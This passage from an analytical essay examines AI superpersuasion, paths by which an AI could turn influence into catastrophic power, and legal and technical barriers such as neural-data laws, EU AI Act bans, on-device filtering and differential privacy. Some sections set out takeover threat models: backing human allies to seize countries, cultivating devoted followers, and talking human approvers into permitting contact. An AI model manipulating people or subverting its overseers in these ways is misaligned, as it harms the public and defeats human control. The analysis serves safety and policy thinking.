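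| Obstacle | What intelligence could improve | What data could improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information from behaviour | Questions and inferences | Length of contact, and access to voice and video | Preferences the person has not yet formed |
| Unpredictable lives | Forecasting methods | Knowledge of recent events and intentions | Accidents and biological chance |
| Cost of simulating a brain | Efficiency of the simulation | Approximate models of behaviour | The need for a scan that no existing instrument can make |
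| Differences between people | Use of what people have in common | Knowledge of how each person responds | People whom no available message would move |
| Suspicion and rivals | Choice of targets, arguments and timing | Early signs of resistance | Other people's power to refuse, investigate and compete |

### The case for superpersuasion

Some humans have been far more persuasive than most. Joseph Smith founded a religion that outlived him, and Lyndon Johnson was famous for winning over reluctant senators. Each succeeded with some people and failed with others. Believers in superpersuasion argue that an AI able to use whichever approach suited each listener would outdo any of these persuaders, even if it invented no new methods.

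The skills may not combine so easily, because many of them depend on who is speaking and where. A threat that works for a large man in person loses most of its force as text in a chat window. Cult leaders have used isolation, group pressure and, in some cases, drugs. Rasputin had influence at the Russian court largely because desperate parents believed he could heal their sick son. An AI could make up for some of this with a convincing voice or face, or by getting a charismatic person to speak for it.

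A stronger argument is that an AI could practise far more than any person. A human negotiator might have 10,000 serious conversations in a career, and an AI system running many copies could have that many in an hour. It could also rehearse on simulated people and share what each copy learned. This would help only if the system could tell which conversations had worked, and critics doubt that developers can measure persuasion at the necessary scale. A shopkeeper can see within minutes whether a customer has bought a coat, but nobody can easily check whether a conversation has permanently changed someone's loyalties. An AI will therefore probably become very good at getting sales and signatures before it becomes equally good at changing loyalties permanently.

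These arguments make mass personalised charisma a plausible danger, at least for an AI with wide access to people, but they give little support to the top two rungs. Joseph Smith and Lyndon Johnson influenced people through hopes, fears and loyalties they already had, and combining the two men's methods would not create a way to bypass those motives.

### From influence to catastrophe

An AI might not need the highest levels of ability to cause a catastrophe. The essay that put the reach of AI developers at almost a billion people argues that an AI would need only the kind of influence that humans have already had. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler gained control of large countries without superhuman abilities. An AI could advise and promote a human ally until that person took power. The ally could then order factories and weapons built, as Stalin did with the Soviet atomic bomb. Once machines could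 run the economy, the AI would no longer need people. The essay also describes a shorter route through the management of an AI company, whose systems write software used all over the world.

Luck is an obvious objection, since most people who try to seize a country fail. Lenin had years of failure before the First World War gave him an opportunity. The essay's author replies that an AI could wait as well, and could back many allies at once. If 100 allies each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

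1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But their chances would not be independent, because the exposure of one plot would put everyone else on guard. The author also argues that dictators' unusual ambition shows that they steered themselves to power. But ambition could be necessary for taking power even if luck decided which ambitious people succeeded. Showing that an AI could reliably engineer such a rise would require comparing the successful plotters with similar people who failed.

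Institutions are a further obstacle. Even dictators depended on armies, parties and officials who could refuse orders or remove them. The author answers that dictators still had enough power to build what an AI would need, and that AI surveillance would make officials easier to control. But this answer describes a ruler already in office and doesn't explain how the ally would get past courts, elections and a suspicious army to take office.

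The ally might also turn against the AI. Someone ambitious enough to seize a country is unlikely to want to follow its advice forever, and could switch to a competitor's system or cut off the AI's electricity. The AI would have to keep this person's trust for years while rival governments, companies and AI systems offered something better.

Some writers imagine a less dramatic route that would not need a dictator, in which a likeable AI becomes a shared contact for talented, discontented people who would not otherwise have met or trusted each other. They might work to improve the AI, defend it in public and discredit its critics, perhaps without being asked. Emotional attachment to chatbots makes this believable on a small scale. The essay goes further and treats people with chatbot-related delusions as proof that AI can already take people over. The case reports don't establish that chatbots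 caused those delusions, and a person having a psychotic episode would be unlikely to help an AI reliably.

An AI might gain power without arguing for it. If it did useful work and appeared safe, companies and governments could keep giving it more responsibility because doing so saved money. It would then only need to persuade people that they could trust it, and they might do so mainly because of its record at work.

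## Legal and technical barriers to access

Laws and engineering can prevent an AI system from reaching people, getting data about them, acting on them, or learning what worked. For example, no system, however intelligent, can analyse a brain recording that never leaves the headset. Lawmakers have given brain data special attention, although AI systems reach far more people through conversation than through brain devices.

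### The channel to the person

People can refuse to wear a headset, but this is harder if refusing could count against them. An employer who offers lorry drivers a band that detects tiredness, for example, may suspect those who do not wear it. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology that addresses this kind of pressure. UNESCO advises governments to let employers use such devices only if each worker has actively agreed and can withdraw at any time. It also recommends that smart glasses and earbuds with neural sensors have a simple opt-out. UN News (2025) describes the Recommendation as non-binding guidance, so employers do not have to follow it unless a government makes it law.

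Preventing AI from reaching people through conversation would mean taking away chatbots that people want to use. EU law instead requires companies to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. This makes impersonation harder, but it may do little to reduce influence. In the experiments on flattery described earlier, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not detectably reduce its effect.

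### Laws on neural data

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that laws on the use of science and technology must give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later a former senator, Guido Girardi, took the American company Emotiv to court over a headset he had bought. Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his brain data.

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to name neural data in its consumer privacy law, and California followed that September, according to Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024). In Colorado, companies generally need consent before they process sensitive data, while Californians can tell a company to limit how it uses theirs. Horiuchi points out that Colorado's category covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. A meditation app that never tries to identify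 the person wearing its headband may therefore fall outside that category.

California's definition of neural data covers information from measuring a person's central or peripheral nervous system. It excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information", as the state's privacy agency quoted the bill when its staff recommended supporting it (CPPA, 2024). The exclusion makes the law easier to apply, because a company can tell from its sensors whether it is covered, but also leaves out most of the methods companies already use to infer what people think.

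### One applicant, two scores

In Horiuchi's example, software labels a job applicant emotionally unstable based on either a headset recording or her old posts. Different legal rules apply depending on the source of the data, even if the two scores are equally accurate and either would keep her from getting the job.

| Rule | Score from a headset | Score from old posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Names brain activity for protection | Does not mention such data |
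| Colorado's neural data law | Does not apply, because the state's consumer privacy law excludes job applicants | Does not apply |
| California's neural data law | Covers the recording | Expressly excludes it |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Applies, and more strictly if the score reveals her health | Applies in the same way |
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | May apply | Does not apply, as the European Commission reads it |
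| UNESCO Recommendation | Covers it, without binding force | Covers it, without binding force |

The GDPR treats the two scores alike because its rules depend on what the information reveals and how the employer uses it. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. Horiuchi notes that an employer can't avoid this restriction by having a manager approve every score without examining it.

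The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, software may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. A system that detects a pilot's tiredness falls outside the ban because tiredness is a physical state.

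The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Commission argues that the Act defines emotion recognition this way elsewhere. But the ban itself contains no such limit, and the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could decide that the ban also covers inferences from text. Even the headset score might fall outside the ban if a court considered emotional instability a lasting trait rather than an emotion.

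### Regulating the inference itself

UNESCO's Recommendation covers neural data and any other data that reveal mental states, such as eye movements or heart rate, because they raise similar ethical problems. It asks governments to consider treating both kinds as sensitive, but it does not specify exactly when a rule should apply or who must do what. Horiuchi's 2026 proposal fills in those details. Its rules would apply when three conditions hold:

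1. technology produces or substantially shapes a score, label or other output;
2. someone treats that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels or is disposed to behave;
3. the output can be linked to an identifiable person.

The rules would not cover a spelling checker unless someone used its records to profile the writer for depression. They would then apply even if the resulting score were worthless.

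Seven yes-or-no questions then sort each use into one of three levels of duty, or into a category that is prohibited by default. Both versions of the applicant's score reach the highest level because the employer uses them for a major decision. The employer would have to show that the score is valid for hiring, submit it to independent review, and give a human reviewer the authority to overrule it. Scoring her secretly would probably be prohibited, since it would combine secrecy, a sensitive attribute and a major decision.

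Some lawyers would rather ban harmful acts directly than create a new category of data. This would work even when a system infers someone's mood and acts on it immediately without storing it. Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative, but replies that a score can pass through several companies before anyone uses it, and a job applicant may need to correct it before it reaches an employer. Horiuchi also accepts that the thresholds between levels are an untested legal design.

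### The case for treating brain data as special

One argument for separate rules concerns how researchers obtained existing brain data. Hanley and colleagues point out that hospitals and laboratories collected many recordings under strict conditions, some of them decades ago, and that developers now reuse them to train brain foundation models with open-ended purposes. A patient who agreed to an epilepsy recording in the 1990s could not have considered whether a company should use it to develop a sleep headband.

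Brain data are also hard to make anonymous. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, explain that the signals reflect the structure and habits of a particular brain, so someone may be able to identify a person from them even after the name is removed. People also have much less control over what a sensor records than over what they post online. A stored recording, like an old post, may reveal more in ten years, when decoders have improved.

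The strongest reason to treat brain devices differently is that some can both record and stimulate. A company that misjudges someone's mood from posts might show them the wrong advert, whereas an implant that makes the same mistake might change the mood itself. Horiuchi would add duties for riskier devices, such as an emergency stop for a closed-loop implant. That seems sensible, because the dangers of brain devices don't justify giving an applicant fewer rights over a score based on her posts, which at present probably reveal more about her than a cheap headset would.

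### Keeping sensitive data inside the device

Engineers can protect brain recordings without relying on the company that receives the data. Suppose a gaming headset has 19 electrodes and takes 250 measurements a second from each, at 16 bits per measurement. Sending the full recording would require 76,000 bits per second. If the headset decodes the signal itself and sends one of four commands each second, the game receives at most 2 bits per second. That is too little to reconstruct the recording, but the game still collects up to 7,200 bits an hour, and slow or erratic commands might show that the player is tired.

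A device that has to send richer data can try to remove the sensitive parts first. Sun and colleagues propose "task necessity" as the test of what may remain. A system that identifies people by their brain activity should not expose their illnesses, and one that helps a patient move an arm should not build up a psychological profile. We can write the goal as

maximise I(Z; Y) − λ I(Z; S)

where Z is the data the device sends, Y is the command the user intends, and S is the sensitive fact. I(Z; Y) is the number of bits that Z reveals about Y, I(Z; S) is the number it reveals about S, and λ sets how much weight to give privacy. The silence training described earlier, which taught a speech decoder to ignore inner speech, had a similar aim.

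This separation has two limits. If depression changes the way someone moves a cursor, no filter can remove every sign of depression without altering the movements. Engineers also have to decide in advance which facts are sensitive and collect examples of them to train the filter. A filter that hides depression may let through signs of early Parkinson's disease that nobody thought to look for.

Deleting old data leaves less to steal or reuse. The California Legislature's *SB 44*, a bill on brain-computer interfaces, would require suppliers to delete neural data once the data have served their purpose. That point is not always clear. Casey Harrell's old recordings, for example, were still useful for training a new speech decoder 600 days after his operation.

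Deleting a recording also doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. Sun and colleagues describe attacks that use a model's outputs to find out whose data helped to train it, or to reconstruct some of those data. Differential privacy limits such attacks by adding random noise during training. It guarantees that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data,

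P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ A)

M is the training procedure and A is any set of possible results. If ε is 0.1, adding someone's recordings can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The guarantee protects people whose data trained the model, but it does not stop anyone from using the model to decode those people's later recordings.

### Bans on manipulation

EU law also restricts what a system may do with the data it has. The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably cover a chatbot that tricks a pensioner into giving away her savings, but probably not one that steers shoppers towards a sponsored book, as in the experiment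 described earlier, because the harm is too small. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way.

The European Commission applies the first ban to brain devices too. Its example is a headset-controlled game that secretly trains players' brains to reveal information such as their bank details. The ban can also cover manipulation that no human intended, including tactics a model learned because people rated them more highly. But the Commission does not consider manipulation a breach if it is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. It is therefore unclear how the ban would apply to something like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI did not design but did reward in training.

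The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, left the bans on manipulation and emotion inference unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date the new bans began to apply. The regulation also gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect companies and demand access to certain AI systems.

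The Act classes AI recruitment systems as high-risk, whatever data they use, so their makers will have to meet standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The new regulation's most important change for the job applicant is that it postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, if an employer scores her from her posts, she has to rely mainly on data protection and employment law.

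### Limits on feedback

A company can't easily learn which messages work unless it can connect them to what people do afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act makes such learning slightly harder by requiring the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology ethics asks governments to address recommendation systems, nudging, marketing to people while they sleep, and closed-loop environments. The Recommendation is also directed at companies and research organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

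Horiuchi would go further and prohibit some closed loops by default. The ban would cover systems that infer a person's mental state and use that inference, without the person's consent or an independent human decision, to change their treatment, bodily movements or an important choice. It would not cover changes to an app's layout.

A chatbot gets feedback from each reply a person sends, and nobody can remove that feedback without ending the conversation. Developers can, however, limit how long it remains useful. If a chatbot keeps no memory of past conversations and its developer doesn't train it on the replies, it can adapt to someone during a conversation but can't use what it learned in later ones. It also couldn't remember users' allergies or their children's names, which many of them want it to do.

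### Developers' own thresholds

Some developers have defined how much manipulative ability they consider dangerous. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels of persuasion risk. At the highest, a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to the top of the ladder described earlier. One of OpenAI's tests compared its models' arguments with ones people had written on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the framework and chose to handle the risk by setting rules for users, including limits on political campaigning, and investigating misuse.

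Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months later. It defined the dangerous level as an ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, enough to risk severe, large-scale harm. The company's trial of manipulative tactics, described earlier, shows how it can test for this. But participants in that trial had little at stake, so somebody still has to judge what the results imply about how people would act with real savings or in a real election.

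Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Neither set a threshold for manipulation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap by naming harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

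### Barriers that an AI could ignore

A company that breaks the AI Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to national security, so an intelligence agency could use a technique that the Act bans companies from using. It also exempts research and development before a product's release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

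A court can't fine or otherwise punish an AI that acts against its developers' wishes. Laws, consent forms and company thresholds would affect the AI only through people, for example by leading a company to install safeguards or withhold a dangerous model. A software filter would stop the AI only if the AI couldn't change the software.

Missing data and missing equipment would limit any AI. If a headband maker deletes every copy of its raw recordings, an AI that later breaks into its servers will not find them. Privacy laws can therefore hinder even an AI that ignores them, if companies comply before it gets access. A chip that can physically transmit only a few commands would also protect the wearer, whatever instructions the AI sent it.

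To manipulate someone through conversation, an AI needs only a network connection and a person willing to reply. Developers can restrict which services it can contact, record its messages where it can't edit them, and require a person to approve any contact with strangers. The AI could then try to persuade the approver. Requiring approval from three people would make this harder. If the AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading all three would be 0.1%. The real chance is probably higher, because an argument that works on one colleague may well work on the others.
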